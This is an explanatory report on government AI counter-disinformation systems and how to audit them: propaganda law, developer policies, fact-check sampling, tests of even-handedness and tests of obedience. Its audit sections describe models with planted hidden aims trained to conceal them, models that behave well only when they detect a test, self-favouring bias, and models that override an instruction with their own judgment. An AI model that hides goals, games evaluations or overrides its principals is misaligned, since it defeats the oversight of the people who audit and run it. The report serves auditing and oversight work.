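| Annual spending condition | Federal agencies and their contractors | Publicity or propaganda within the United States that Congress has not authorised | Renewed since 1951; section 718 of the spending law for the 2026 financial year |
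| Title 10, section 2241a | Defense Department | Publicity or propaganda within the United States that no law specifically authorises | Permanent since 2009; still in force in July 2026 |
| Title 22, section 1461-1a | State Department and the US Agency for Global Media | Using money for certain foreign information programmes to influence American public opinion | In force; Congress relaxed it in 2013 |

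Congress has to renew the first provision with each spending law, and the 2026 financial year ended on 30 September. Temporary funding laws normally carry such conditions forward.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, decides what counts as propaganda. Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), an advocacy group's summary, describes three forbidden categories: purely partisan material, self-glorification, and covert communications that seem to come from an independent source. Agencies may still openly inform the public about their work.

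Two GAO decisions involved conduct close to what a covert AI system would do. In 2005 the GAO ruled against the Office of National Drug Control Policy, which had supplied ready-made news stories that local television stations broadcast as independent journalism. In 2015 it ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency over a social media campaign. Supporters had agreed to post a message the agency had written, but their followers could not see that the agency was its author. An agency whose AI wrote posts for volunteers to share under their own names would do the same thing on a larger scale.

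Neither decision depended on showing that the message was false or had harmed anyone. American spending law therefore restricts truthful posts from a hidden government source more strictly than the EU's manipulation ban does. An official who knowingly overspends in this way faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The GAO itself cannot prosecute.

The rules protect only people in the United States. The limits on the Defense Department did not stop it from telling Filipinos that China's vaccine was fake, because that campaign was aimed abroad. Foreign and domestic audiences are also hard to separate online. Section 1461-1a of the U.S. Code allows broadcasts for foreign audiences even if Americans are likely to see them. Guidelines from the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM, 2019) allow staff to use social media to reach people overseas but not to try to build an audience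 at home.

### Who does this work now?

Platforms do much of the everyday detection and removal of manipulation campaigns. Lahmann (2024), in *AI in the age of distrust*, stresses the difference between a company enforcing rules on its own service and a state monitoring people across all services. Users have a contract with the company and can leave, but they cannot opt out of the state's monitoring.

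The EU publicly counters Russian propaganda mainly through the East StratCom Task Force, which its diplomatic service set up in 2015. The task force runs EUvsDisinfo, a website and database where it exposes and answers Russian claims under the EU's own name. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, founded in 2014, concentrates on research and strategy. The EU also funds AI tools, including vera.ai, which helps fact-checkers verify material, and TITAN, which is meant to teach users to spot false content for themselves.

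In November 2025 the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan to protect elections and public debate. Its main part is a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU countries can choose to share information and warnings about manipulation campaigns. The plan also promises support for a network of independent fact-checkers. It relies more on detection and independent groups than on governments trying to persuade the public.

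The United States, by contrast, cut back its work against foreign influence. In December 2024 Congress let the authority expire for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the office that had taken over the Global Engagement Center's work, and accused it of helping to censor Americans. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which analysed foreign influence campaigns for the intelligence agencies.

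Rubio's accusation reflects a real difficulty, since false stories cross borders and an office that tracks foreign propaganda will also come across Americans who repeat it. But most of these offices analysed, investigated or exposed foreign campaigns, and closing them removed sources of public warnings. The closures did not end the Pentagon's influence work, much of which is secret.

### What AI developers allow governments to do

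A government that buys access to a commercial model also has to follow the developer's terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its models for manipulation, deception, political campaigning, or foreign or domestic election interference. They require the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. An electoral authority that openly corrected false voting dates would probably not break these rules, but an agency that ran fake accounts would break them.

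In 2024 Anthropic made an exception to its policy for selected government agencies. It allowed them to use its Claude models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including detecting covert influence campaigns, but still barred them from using the models for disinformation campaigns or censorship.

Such policies are weaker than law. A company can rewrite them or grant an exception in a confidential contract, and the public may never learn of it. A government can also run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, where no developer sees the output. A parliament that wants to stop its government from secretly persuading citizens therefore has to pass a law that covers the military and the intelligence services as well as civilian ministries.

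## How can the defensive system itself be checked?

Outsiders can check a defensive system's accuracy fairly well, and with enough test cases they can tell whether it favours its sponsor. They are much worse at finding an aim deliberately hidden in it. Suppose an electoral authority runs a chatbot that answers rumours about voting. Critics would want to know whether its claims are true, whether it treats all sides alike, whether it would lie if the authority told it to, and whether it has an undisclosed aim. A system can pass one of these checks and fail the others, so each needs its own test.

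### Accuracy, claim by claim

An auditor can check accuracy by splitting each AI reply in logs of real conversations into separate claims. An AI with web search rates every claim, and people then review a sample of the ratings. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used the automated part of this method on their dialogues for and against conspiracy theories. Their checker rated 95,707 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average conversation contained about 35 claims, but only 12 or 13 were concrete and relevant to the theory under discussion.

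In the debunking dialogues with a truth constraint, 4 per cent of the claims scored below 40, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim false. That is roughly one false claim in every two conversations, although some of the low scores may be the checker's mistakes, which human reviewers can identify. The reviewers also have to sample claims that the checker passed, or they won't find the false ones it missed.

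This check fails when the checker and the chatbot rely on the same bad sources. On the first day of a rumour, both may find the same false article, and the checker will then rate the chatbot's false claim as accurate. A sponsoring authority can cause the same problem by accident. If its website contains an error and the checker relies on that website, the error will get a high score. The auditor therefore needs sources that the sponsor does not control. The auditor must also choose which logs to review, because the sponsor could select only those in which the chatbot performed well.

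The auditor should rate the AI's conclusion as well as its individual claims. In the same three experiments, the checker rated 91 per cent of participants' theories as false and 2 per cent as true. Because the researchers assigned the AI's side at random, a few people probably heard it argue against something true. A public debunking service that accepted any topic would sometimes argue against true beliefs too.

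### Whether the argument as a whole misleads

A system that misleads people with true statements can pass a claim-by-claim check. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied dialogues in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories. In the quarter of these dialogues with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments, not far from the averages for all the dialogues promoting conspiracy theories.

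A better test is whether people keep their new belief after hearing the best case against it:

1. A person talks to the defensive system and rates their belief.
2. Another speaker, whom the sponsor does not control, presents the strongest honest case for the other side, including anything the system left out.
3. The person rates the belief again.

If the system persuaded people by leaving things out, much of the change should disappear by the last step. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran a similar test when they gave people corrections after the dialogues. In the fourth experiment, these corrections undid the effect of promotion but not that of debunking. This is a good sign for debunking, but the corrections only dealt with false statements, so a test for paltering would have to cover omissions as well.

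An honest system could also fail this test, because a skilled opponent can talk people out of true beliefs. The auditor therefore needs a comparison group of people who hold a well-established belief on a similar subject. If the opposing case weakens that belief by 5 points, a 5-point fall after the defensive system's conversation is not evidence against the system.

Tests with human participants are slow and expensive, and AI is not yet a good substitute for human participants. Shen and colleagues had language models predict how much a conversation would change a person's belief. The predictions correlated with the real changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change. An auditor could still use these predictions to choose conversations for closer study.

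### DeliberationBench

Fact-checking cannot settle whether a country should adopt a new voting system, but a defensive chatbot may influence what people think about it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging an AI's influence by comparing it with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again. People with opposing politics can accept this as a fair way to change minds even if they dislike the result.

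The benchmark uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting rules and chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each a group of related proposals and one of six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed the proposals with the model, which was not instructed to persuade them. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

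The researchers then compared the average change for each proposal with the change in the original poll. Suppose poll participants had moved towards nuclear power and away from cash grants for all adults. A model that moved people towards both would match the poll on the first proposal and differ from it on the second.

The conversations tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls. This association was statistically significant for both the general policy questions and the chatbot questions, and it also appeared within political party groups. It did not appear in the travel group, so merely talking to an AI does not explain it. The six models differed little in their influence, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

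In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the 0–10 scale, but after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents would, but they did not test this.

For a defensive system, the benchmark is most useful as a warning that something may be wrong. A divergence from the poll may have an innocent explanation, since an AI could know something the poll's participants did not. Hewitt and colleagues consider a divergence especially worrying if it benefits the company that made the model, and the same reasoning applies to a government that sponsors a defensive system.

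A good match is weaker evidence, because a chatbot could produce the same average change by pressuring people. The polls may also be slanted, since experts choose the briefing material. Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. They also left out subjects such as immigration, where the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. There will be no poll on a new rumour.

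### Swapping the beneficiary

To test even-handedness, an auditor writes pairs of false claims that differ mainly in whom they help. For example, one claim might be that the electoral authority ignored a warning about its counting machines, and the other that it fixed them before anyone complained. The auditor puts both claims to the chatbot many times and compares how often and how firmly it corrects each one.

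The pairs are necessary because a simple count of corrections can mislead. If one party spreads three times as many false claims as another, a fair system will correct it about three times as often.

Favouritism can be hard to see in any single conversation because each missed correction looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose the chatbot corrects 90 per cent of the falsehoods that hurt its sponsor but only 85 per cent of those that help it. An auditor would need to test about 700 claims of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

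*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found this kind of bias in models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, which tended to discuss controversies about their own maker more favourably than those about other companies. The bias could be detected only in larger statistical tests, not in normal use. The paper also criticises Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should be even-handed about politics but also avoid harming the company's reputation. An electoral authority could easily give its chatbot a similar instruction, such as to protect public confidence in the count, without thinking of it as an order to lie.

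Bias can also lie in tone. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and has a model argue for and against each. It then compares the tone of the answers and how much real help they give. A model that praises one president more warmly than the other would do badly on tone even if every sentence were accurate.

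### Developers' neutrality tests and their critics

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of political bias. Anthropic gives its models pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing viewpoints, and an automated grader judges whether the model treats both equally well. A model that defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence would score poorly. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent.

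OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI found GPT-5 about 30 per cent less biased than its earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the most biased answers.

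Both companies publish enough of their methods for others to criticise, and Anthropic also released its test questions. One criticism is that AI models do the grading. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which used 1,350 of Anthropic's question pairs, warns that a grader may prefer the style of a model from its own family.

Anthropic checked its political bias results by having GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

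The companies also choose what to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Fortune (2025) points out that the company presented its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to look neutral.

A chatbot can also have a low overall rate of bias but a much higher rate on political questions. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of these responses have nothing to do with politics. If, hypothetically, one response in 100 were political, up to 1 per cent of political answers could be biased. The test also leaves out web search, which a chatbot needs to answer new rumours.

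Outside tests find more slant than the companies' own scores suggest. Stray, Yang and Luo (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge neutrality by whether people on opposing sides approve of an answer. They collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people on 20 issues. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. But some answers won high approval from both sides even on issues where the sides strongly disagreed, so the standard is achievable.

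Research at the Stanford Graduate School of Business also measured how people see the models' political slant, with partly different results. Both Democrats and Republicans saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, followed by those of xAI, which makes Grok, and saw Google's as close to neutral. The studies may have used different model versions and questions, so an auditor has to test the version in use rather than rely on the developer's general reputation.

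The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test of chatbots based on the 2022 Danish election. All the chatbots came out at or left of the political centre, and when asked to advise fictitious voters, they recommended some parties far more often than others. An electoral authority could avoid this particular bias by having its chatbot decline to recommend a party.

None of these tests can replace the fact-check, because both sides may approve of a wrong answer and one side may dislike an accurate correction.

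### Ordering it to spread a falsehood

To test whether the system would obey a dishonest sponsor, an auditor acts as the sponsor and orders it to lie, for example to tell voters that polling stations close two hours early. The auditor counts how often it refuses. The test should include orders to debunk true claims, such as a correct report that a counting machine failed, because a sponsor would be most tempted to misuse a debunking system in this way.

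Anthropic's election test pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. In simulated conversations that imitated an influence campaign step by step, the models responded appropriately 94 and 90 per cent of the time. A determined sponsor would try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 27 per cent of the time.

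A good test score applies only to the kinds of request tested. In the experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, argued for conspiracy theories in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers told it to. This does not contradict a good score on an election test, because the researchers' instructions concerned conspiracy theories in general.

A sponsor can also get around refusals by giving the system false information. The debunking chatbot in the Charlie Kirk experiment relied on the researchers' briefing. If an electoral authority put a false statement in such a briefing, the chatbot could repeat it without recognizing it as false, and so have no reason to refuse. Auditors should test the system with false briefings as well as false orders, and see whether it checks briefings against outside sources.

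How much the system should resist its sponsor is a dilemma. If it obeys every order, anyone who gains control of it, including the next government or a hacker, can use it as a weapon. If it overrides its sponsor, power shifts to the system or to the company that trained it, and voters can't remove either.

When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, it openly refused in 15.6 per cent of conversations, but in 62.5 per cent it argued against the theory instead. That protected the participants, since nearly all the theories were false. But models also make mistakes about recent events, as when the chatbot in the Kirk experiment told people that Kirk had not been murdered. A model that misclassified an electoral authority's correct announcement as false, and argued against it when told to promote it, would mislead voters in the authority's name.

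The safest compromise is to let the system refuse an order but not act on its own view. It would record the refusal where the auditor can see it and pass the matter to a person. The sponsor could still publish the statement, but a named official would have to do so.

### Searching for hidden aims

A system may also have an aim that nobody in the sponsoring agency knows about. Its developer or a hostile insider might have trained the aim in, or it might have arisen by accident. To study how well auditors can find such aims, researchers plant one in a model and have others look for it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with introducing this kind of audit in 2025. In their test, three of four human teams found the planted aim.

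*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the search into a repeatable test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted these using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents about the model, then trained the models not to confess.

The auditor was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

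| Audit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only, all models | 35.5% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Best tool, an easier group trained on documents | 86.6% |
| Average of all methods, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool had another AI write many fragments of text for the model to continue outside the usual chat format. In these continuations, models sometimes revealed what they had learned to hide in conversation. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped in some cases but did worse overall.

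One behaviour planted in some models was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditor limited to ordinary conversation rarely noticed it. A dishonest sponsor could similarly build a chatbot that recognised an auditor's questions and gave its best answers to those. Auditors should therefore do some testing through ordinary users' accounts.

The success rates could overstate or understate how well a real audit would do. A stronger AI auditor might find more, but this auditor had ten guesses, and an aim that arose gradually during training might be harder to find than one planted in a short burst. Every model had something to find, so the results do not show how often an auditor would report a problem in a system that has none. Such false positives are a real danger because one of the tools, designed to make models more honest, often led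 them to describe faults they did not have.

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods. An auditor who can reach the model only through a chat window cannot make such adjustments.

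Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Auditors who rely on written reasoning may therefore miss more of what leads to a model's answers, so access to its internal activity becomes more important.

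*Spilling the Beans* takes a different approach and trains a model to report its own hidden objectives. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's internal activity or original training data, but does need a copy that can be trained further. The auditor would still be unsure how far to trust the reports, because AuditBench succeeded in training its models to confess much less often.

Good behaviour in one setting is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to instil certain values and behaviour in a model, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A chatbot that learned to be honest about vaccines may be less careful about an election. Auditors should test such a system on subjects, languages and kinds of question its training did not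 cover.

### What 1,000 clean conversations prove

Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no violation. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance that n random conversations contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system breaks the rules in 0.3 per cent of its conversations (p = 0.3 per cent), the chance that an audit of 1,000 conversations (n = 1,000) finds no violations is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. By the usual 95 per cent standard, an auditor who finds none can rule out higher rates but not this one. If the system holds a million conversations, 3,000 of them could still contain violations.

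The highest rate that a clean sample leaves open is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Conversations read, all clean | Highest rate still possible (95% confidence) | Violations in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 10 |

These figures assume that readers notice every violation. If they notice only half, the possible violation rate doubles. The auditor can use AI to screen hundreds of thousands of conversations, but the result is then only as reliable as the AI's ability to recognise violations.

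A random sample is also a poor way to find rare but predictable problems. If 1 per cent of conversations concern a scandal at the electoral authority, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them. Even if all ten follow the rules, the chatbot could still be breaking them in up to 26 per cent of its conversations about the scandal. The auditor should therefore draw a separate, larger sample from conversations where the sponsor has most to gain from dishonesty, and another from the last days before the vote.

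The calculation covers only conversations like those in the sample. If the sponsor changes the model or its instructions, the auditor has to start again.

### Checks while the system is running

A control group can show how the system affects the public as a whole, which conversation logs cannot. The operator could randomly give one user in ten a plain page of sourced facts instead of the chatbot. An independent team would later ask both groups about false rumours, true reports and their trust in the count. If the chatbot's users doubted both the rumours and the true reports more than the other group did, the chatbot would be spreading general scepticism. If the two groups gave the same answers, the authority would have no reason to keep paying for a chatbot.

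Some people would object to withholding protection from a tenth of users, but these users would still get the facts, and nobody could be sure beforehand that the chatbot would serve them better.

Public logs let people outside the official audit look for problems. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues put the conversations from their research online for anyone to browse. An electoral authority would have to be more careful, because people's questions can reveal their politics. It could publish conversations with the users' consent and without identifying details, and give the auditor access to the rest.

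The chatbot's instructions, briefings and model version should be public, with the date of every change, because one new line in the instructions can make an earlier audit's findings invalid. Publication would help attackers look for weaknesses, but they can already test the chatbot by talking to it. The auditor also needs to receive a copy of each log as it is created, so that the sponsor cannot delete an embarrassing one.

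Independent auditors can still be accused of bias. Anthropic is working with three outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, objected that the three had received significant funding from left-leaning organisations, although one is a centre-right think tank and another has also received centre-right grants. Anthropic replied that it works with institutions from across the political spectrum. Funding alone does not show that a review is biased, but the dispute shows that an auditor chosen by the developer may not convince critics.

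An electoral authority could let the main parties each nominate an auditor with the same access to the system. Agreement among the auditors would carry more weight than a single report, and where they disagreed, the public could compare their evidence. The auditors would need fixed terms, so that the authority could not replace one who found a problem, and the right to publish without the authority's permission.

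The rules for shutting the system down should also be in place before it starts. Otherwise, officials who have spent money on it will be deciding whether a problem is serious enough to stop. The rules might require a pause if

- more than 2 per cent of claims in a weekly sample are false;
- the system corrects falsehoods that hurt its sponsor significantly more often than those that help it;
- its users come to doubt true reports more than the control group does;
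- anyone orders it to spread a falsehood, whether or not it obeys.

The 2 per cent limit is only an example. It would be strict, since 4 per cent of the claims in the truth-constrained debunking dialogues counted as false.

The auditors, rather than the sponsor, should be able to order the pause. Attackers might try to provoke errors so that the chatbot goes offline just before the vote. The authority should therefore have a simpler replacement ready, such as a page of staff-checked facts, and should restore the chatbot only after the auditors have tested the repair. A fixed end date would also help, because the authority would then have to justify keeping the system after the election.
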